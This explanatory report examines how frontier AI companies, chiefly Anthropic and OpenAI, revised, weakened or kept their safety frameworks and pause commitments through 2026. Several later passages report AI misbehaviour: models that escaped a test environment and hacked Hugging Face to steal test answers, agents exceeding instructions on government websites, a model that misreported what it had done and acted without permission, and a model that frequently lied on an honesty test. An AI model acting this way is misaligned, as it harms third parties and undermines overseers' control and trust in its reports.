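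Karnofsky also doesn't expect a pause to persuade governments, because the evidence of danger is likely to remain ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. He thinks a company that paused on evidence like this would appear to be raising a false alarm.

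### Why strict triggers might discourage honesty

Karnofsky's other main argument is that a pause commitment puts pressure on the people who assess the models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

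Suppose that tests leave the assessors 60% confident that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means installing better filters, they can declare it crossed and install them, which is roughly what Anthropic did with ASL-3. If it means halting development for a year, their colleagues will ask whether 60% is enough, and perhaps later whether 80% is. Version 2.2 was meant to prevent this by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. With ambiguous evidence, that rule would have required a pause, so Anthropic would have been strongly tempted to bend it.

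There is no independent evidence of how strong the pressure was, but Karnofsky's account is believable, partly because it doesn't make his employer look good. Even so, Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky says suitable outsiders are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Anthropic has therefore been piloting outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but has promised them only for some reports on highly capable models.

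Karnofsky also thought that the old policy distorted Anthropic's safety work. It led the company to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how quickly data can leave its systems, and possibly to neglect duller improvements to its general security. The options for preparing for ASL-4 seemed to be either long shots or ordinary incremental work. He designed the Roadmap to set ambitious goals that the teams involved still thought they could reach.

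### Did the dispute with the Pentagon play a part?

Anthropic published version 3.0 while it was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. The evidence suggests the dispute didn't cause the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, said staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months.

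Anthropic sets its rules for customers in a separate usage policy, so dropping the pause commitment also wouldn't have settled a dispute about military use. Mowshowitz criticised the rewrite at length but credited the company for not giving in to the Pentagon.

The dispute could still have affected when Anthropic published the policy, since Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved it only "very recently". But he, Karnofsky and Thomas give no evidence that it did. When Anthropic blamed the political climate for the change, it was referring to Washington's reluctance to regulate AI.

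### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic followed its own rules when it changed the policy. It had always reserved the right to amend it, and it published the new text on the day it took effect. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a TIME report. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels whose requirements it thought it might be unable to meet.

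Some defenders go further and argue that the promise was always conditional. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, points out that METR's original essay suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the commitment than other critics, partly because of Anthropic's own escape clause.

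This defence is only partly right. METR suggested a broad escape clause, but Anthropic's first policy had only a narrow exception for extreme emergencies and the footnote about rivals' models. Anthropic didn't add a broader clause until October 2024, and even that depended on what a rival did. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic can now cross a threshold before any rival does. Anthropic never invoked the clause, and instead removed the promise that it qualified.

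The stronger complaint is that Anthropic benefited from letting people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but rejected the charge about legislation. He said the voluntary commitments were meant to make legislation easier, and had exposed the flaws in precise thresholds before anyone wrote them into law.

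Thomas also admitted that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and said this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Hubinger maintains that he said only where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

The timing makes the complaint more serious. Three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy, which still opened with the pause commitment. One employee's proposal isn't a company decision, but for most of a year outsiders relied on the commitment without knowing that a senior employee who worked mainly on the policy wanted to remove it. Anthropic followed its procedures, but it broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, because it had encouraged people to count on the commitment.

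### Was it a good decision?

Several of the harshest critics think Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting it wouldn't keep the promise, rather than quietly changing the text just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, but came to prefer an open change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anyone who saw a reasonable chance of a pause should consider the change a bigger loss.

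One drawback of dropping the commitment is losing the signal a pause would have sent. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk while defending the model's release. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear tripwires, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that sets off the alarm. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document on what they might be, but he doesn't think he could define them well enough to make a commitment.

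Rivals may also copy the retreat without the extra transparency. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will cite its example when they weaken their own. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so there was little to lose. He hopes that competitors will publish Risk Reports too, and that outsiders will press them to match the best ones. He admits that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report, and public pressure will do little if a company publishes none.

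It is also unclear whether the new goals will drive as much safety work as the old policy did. Anthropic credits that policy with making it build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support, rather than because they feared a halt. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will produce the same pressure, and Karnofsky calls it "very much an open question".

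Anthropic's own argument also implies that it should do more in politics. Williams and Freund say that if no company can make AI safe alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, made a similar point more angrily, saying that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't change when its own leaders could help create it. Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down together.

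I think Anthropic was right to announce the change early, but it could still have committed to more. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval to release especially capable models. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while competitors continued, so the argument about competitors doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

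### What is a promise worth if its author can rewrite it?

The commitment had some value even though Anthropic could drop it. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of hard work, so Anthropic couldn't change the policy on a whim. The old policy also led the company to build its ASL-3 protections, which it says it could afford. But no outsider could veto the change, and Anthropic made it before the more expensive requirements came due.

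Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that a looser commitment is worse. That is a sensible way to treat a plan, but it defeats much of the purpose of a commitment, which is to hold even when the company later sees good reasons to break it. If Anthropic can reconsider the merits whenever it likes, outsiders have to predict its judgement as well as read its policy. Mowshowitz concludes that all they can do is decide how much to trust its leaders.

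Habryka suggested that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, rather than "committed" to them. The company still uses the word "committed". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in defense of the new policy that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, the company was "committed to doing as well or better".

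## How have other companies weakened or missed their commitments?

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment and published its reasons. Retreats at other companies have mostly been smaller and harder to spot. Some companies changed a promise without drawing attention to it, some released models before publishing a safety report or without one, and some interpreted their own rules in ways that critics dispute.

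### OpenAI announced only part of its rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four dangers the company tracked. A model scored "high" if its output could sway people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards.

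OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said so in its announcement and change log. It explained that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria, which require, among other things, that a harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

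Experts disagreed about the change, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with the risk, partly because that risk is hard to test for before release. But OpenAI had sketched some tests in 2023. One would measure whether a model's political articles changed more minds than articles by people, and another whether its phishing emails could get employees to hand over their passwords.

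OpenAI has since included "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories in its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The law seems to have led OpenAI to restore some of what it had removed from its voluntary policy.

In 2023, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. Since 2025, it has promised outside testing only where it thinks a release warrants it, a change its announcement didn't mention. The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often the audits took place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI had ignored the old promise, so the new wording was more honest, even though it committed OpenAI to less.

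OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power a task needs. A model that did this today might not be Critical, because the 2025 threshold requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold acceleration in progress. In cybersecurity, one of the two routes to Critical became easier to meet. It used to require the ability to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", and now requires the ability to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

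### Comparing an old passage with a new one

The change that former staff criticized most concerned fine-tuning, which is extra training given to a finished model for a narrow purpose. Someone who wants help with a weapon could fine-tune a model on the relevant science, which might make it far more useful to them than the original.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models OpenAI tests | Base models with carefully written prompts, and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | A version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software |
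| When it tests fine-tuned models | As a standard part of measuring risk before safeguards | Depends on the access people will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
| How often it tests | Continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if its forecasts justify this |

Suppose a model gives poor advice on making a pathogen, but good advice after a month of extra training on virology. OpenAI should have discovered this under the 2023 text, but under the 2025 text it might not check unless it plans to release the weights.

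There is a reasonable case for the new rule. People who can reach a model only through OpenAI's service can't retrain it however they like, so testing what they could do with full control may overstate the danger. OpenAI also says that letting customers fine-tune an existing model can trigger a new assessment. But a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them freely, and the old test would have given some idea of how dangerous that would be.

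In its change log, OpenAI described this part of the update as providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. That is accurate, but the log leaves out that a test OpenAI had promised to run was now conditional. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed within a day and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

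The change may not have affected OpenAI's testing, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the company had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions too. If so, OpenAI made the text match what it was already doing, and critics could no longer call the missing tests a breach.

### Late and missing safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. In its announcement of the new framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", so it has to publish only for models it considers frontier models. A full report on every minor model would add little, but a short statement of why GPT-4.1 posed no new danger would have let outsiders check the decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies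 were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was clearly a frontier model, in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish detailed results of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping them. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on individual models, so it is hard to prove that a late report is a breach. But a report published after a model's release can't help anyone question the decision to release it.

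### OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as reaching the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. For models at that level, the framework lists safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or escaping their control, which apply when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without these safeguards and of breaking Californian law, which OpenAI denied.

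OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

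The text partly supports both sides. OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with", which links cyber risk to long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the table's risk column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the text was unclear and that the safeguards might depend on autonomy, which supports the company on this point. But if a careful reader could see the problem when the framework was new, OpenAI could have fixed it before it had a model to release.

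OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, yet it relied on substitute tests and staff judgement to decide the safeguards weren't needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement may still fall short of the threshold, but if OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy as to cybersecurity, it might well have had to apply the safeguards.

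The question came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment. They had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking, and reportedly acted on their own for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. Both models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged that model.

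Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several experts also thought the hack showed Critical abilities, which should have led OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed but noted that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about this. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

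The word "halt" is open to interpretation too. OpenAI continued some work on Astra in the weeks between first suspecting that the model was Critical and declaring it so on 1 September. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the company's strictest security rules, while much of the work remained paused. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. It could argue that the duty to halt began only with the declaration, by which time it had the safeguards. But in February, it had applied High safeguards simply because it could not rule out High abilities.

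### Did Google's Deep Think need new tests?

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think, according to Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that the results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published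 separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven, and a better score on puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But Google's trigger is an increase in performance, and this one is hard to call immaterial. Google may well have run the tests it had promised, but outsiders can't verify that without published results.

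### xAI exceeded its own limit

xAI had only a draft framework ready by the Seoul deadline of February 2025, and much of it consisted of placeholders. A fuller version came in August, which still put xAI ahead of the signatories that have never published one.

In the August version, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. The limit was generous, but about a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

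xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that takes actions than in one that only chats. A coding agent that misreports what it has done could cause serious trouble, so an exemption for such models would need a better reason than their purpose. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That might reflect real progress, or xAI might have worked on the model until it passed.

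The precise number made the problem easy to see because anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had to argue about which column of a table a phrase belonged to. Companies that publish exact limits therefore risk more accusations than those that write vaguely, and a simple count of breaches would be unfair to the more precise companies.

### Promises on military use and computing power

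Companies have also dropped promises outside their safety frameworks. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. After The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that would allow some national security work. In February 2025, Google deleted a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. It was more open about the change than OpenAI, publishing a blog post that argued democracies should lead in AI.

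OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, but nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the shortfall.

### How outsiders find a quiet rollback

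Changes to a policy can be found by comparing dated copies, and software can do the first pass. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, stores old and new versions of companies' policy pages and counts the sentences that changed. On 11 August 2026, it recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the only change was to a link promoting another article. The page it compared had eight sentences, while the framework itself is about 20 pages long. A tracker like this can flag trivial changes to a web page and miss changes to the document that the page links to.

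People are better at judging what a change means. The most revealing ones are often a few words long:

- "Will" becomes "may" or "should".
- The company adds a condition such as "if we deem".
- A number or date disappears.
- A task moves from an outside body to the company.

Companies also move passages around, so a reader has to search the whole new document for each old promise before concluding that it was removed. The company's change log is the last thing to check, because it shows which changes the company chose to point out.

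Comparing versions of a policy won't reveal a promise that a company leaves in place and ignores. Outsiders have to compare the policy with what the company does, as the Midas Project does on its Watchtower site, which tracks violations as well as changes. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it was activating the safeguards for High cyber models. It did not acknowledge until page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its conclusions deserve checking, but it links its accusations to public documents.

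Current and former employees can see more than outsiders, though their accounts can be hard to confirm. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI's 2023 framework had made the team responsible for testing models and reporting monthly to the company's leaders and board. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI preparedness team* without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, who all reported to the company's head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the different risks, only whether that still amounts to a team.

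### Telling a revision from a retreat

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a framework. Tests go out of date, and a poorly defined risk category can take staff away from worse dangers. One way to judge a change is to ask whether the new rules would catch a dangerous model that the old rule would have caught. If they would, the change is a revision rather than a weakening, even if much of the wording has gone.

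When a company weakens a safety commitment, its reason matters. New evidence that a danger is smaller than it seemed, or that a safeguard doesn't work, can justify a weaker rule. Wanting to save money or keep up with a rival may be understandable, but weakening a rule for those reasons is a retreat. The stated reason is less believable if the company makes the change just before the rule would have applied, or describes the weakening as a clarification.

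| Change | Would the new rule catch the same model? | Company's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Probably not before release | It doesn't meet the criteria for severe harm | An open retreat with an arguable reason |
| OpenAI makes tests of fine-tuned models conditional | Only if it plans to release the weights | Tests should match the access people will have | A partial retreat, poorly announced |
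| OpenAI makes outside checks optional | Only if it decides to ask for them | None in the announcement | A retreat |
| OpenAI rewords one route to Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, and some less capable models too | None in the announcement | A stronger rule |
| OpenAI ties misalignment safeguards to autonomy | Only if the model can also work alone for long periods | The old wording was ambiguous | A retreat, unless OpenAI always meant this |

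OpenAI's next framework will be a good case for this test. The company is rewriting the document because models are reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version drops the duty to halt and lets OpenAI keep training a model like Astra while it works out the safeguards, that will be a retreat, even if the rest of the document is longer and stricter.

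## How well are the commitments kept, and have they ever held a model back?

Companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep or good for business, such as describing what their models can do. They have published much less evidence that they keep the harder ones, such as guarding model weights. OpenAI held models back in the summer and autumn of 2026 after security failures, so it is hard to tell how much its safety framework contributed to those decisions.

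### Scoring the White House pledges

The most thorough measurement is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 signatories of 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

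The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that were already doing more may have been more likely to join, so this doesn't show that membership helps.

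Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average was raised by companies that make no audio or image models, which got full marks. Full marks were worth four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none earned all three points. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, which is odd because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it.

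Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would want to do that anyway to sell the models.

Scores like these measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight pledges was about reporting to the public, so a company could guard its weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero for it. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but for each of the three security indicators at least one company published enough to earn the point.

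The scores can also be too generous. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. The researchers recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they did for each pledge, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing changed anything.

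### Counting frameworks and grading companies

METR's lists give a rough measure of how well companies have kept the Seoul commitments. Of the 20 signatories, 12 published a frontier safety framework, and only six of those frameworks had thresholds as well as conditions for halting both deployment and development. Even those six companies may not have followed their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public information and a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The industry as a whole did worst on existential safety, which includes keeping control of very capable systems.

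xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the three had answered the survey, so missing information may explain part of their low grades. Mistral also objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers, including the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, share its concerns. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but the reviewers judged whether companies do enough, which is a harder test than whether they keep their promises. OpenAI could show that it had met 25 of the 30 White House indicators and still get a C, partly because the White House had asked for so little.

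The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". All four were among the six companies with the full set of conditions on METR's lists. But the ranking poorly predicted which company would pause first. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, days after Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

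### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's decision to switch on its ASL-3 protections is the clearest case of a company taking on a burden because of its framework. Without the framework's rule that a model counts as dangerous until shown otherwise, Anthropic could easily have waited for better evidence.

However, the policy didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 4, which launched with the protections already running. OpenAI made a similar effort that June, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a precedent for how the company handled Astra.

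### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused different kinds of work at different times in 2026, but never paused everything. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Briefly for some runs, longer for others | The Hugging Face breach |
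| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Tests suggesting that Astra might be Critical |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The breach and the Astra tests |
| Training of the latest models | From 25 September; OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October | The disclosure that its agents had misbehaved on government websites |
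| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI released a later model instead | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI used the time in August to close some large gaps. Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI extended it to all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false. The company also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems.

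Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran tests based on the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the protections were good enough for release under its framework.

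The model, now called GPT-6 Astra, came out two days later. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, followed by paying customers in the following days (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. The company had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that it was "a certain number of weeks". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length matters less than whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. A month could be enough by that measure, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

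### Did the framework slow Astra down?

The breach explains the two-week pause. The OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. OpenAI learned of the hack only a week after it happened, which gave it good reason to stop regardless of what its framework required.

The framework deserves more credit for what happened on 7 August. After testing Astra for a few days, OpenAI decided one evening that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, and it told the public the next day. The finding brought new requirements. For example, OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, whereas Sol needed this only during reinforcement learning and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow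 development until it had the right safeguards.

But the framework doesn't explain why OpenAI held back its largest training run. The company said it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and accept human oversight, and that this required going beyond the framework. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman said the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so a model that becomes less obedient without becoming more capable may not trigger it.

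Staff may also have pushed OpenAI towards the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked Altman's interest in a joint slowdown to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. But people leave companies for many reasons, and none of this shows that employees forced the August decision.

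There is less evidence that the government held the model back. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests nobody had ordered it. But the company knew officials were watching, because it was already dealing with a voluntary federal review of new models.

Some people doubted that safety was the reason for OpenAI's pause. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes online commenters who pointed out that a laboratory could cite safety as its reason for pausing a training run that was going badly, and that outsiders couldn't tell. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed.

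That pressure means a company loses more by deliberately delaying a model, but it also gives the company more reason to disguise a failure. The theory that the run failed looks weak for Astra itself, since OpenAI released the model within weeks and it was much better at hacking than Sol. The theory is harder to rule out for the larger run, because OpenAI has published little about it.

Most likely, the breach made OpenAI willing to stop, while the framework determined which model got the strictest treatment and gave the company a reason it could state publicly. The framework would have faced a much harder challenge if the same test results had come in a summer without a breach.

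### The second pause and the shelved model

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had more safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

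The following Monday, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had called the previous Astra its most aligned model to date less than four weeks earlier.

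OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of a company giving up a product for safety. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI wasn't just dropping a weak model. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

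But that bar was not one of the framework's capability thresholds. The model failed because of how it behaved in tests run by OpenAI's own researchers. The framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in very capable models, so it may have encouraged the testing, but Jain explained the decision in terms of the model's reliability.

Politics may have affected the timing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a less obedient model days after admitting to trouble on government websites. It had both political and technical reasons to hold the model back, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

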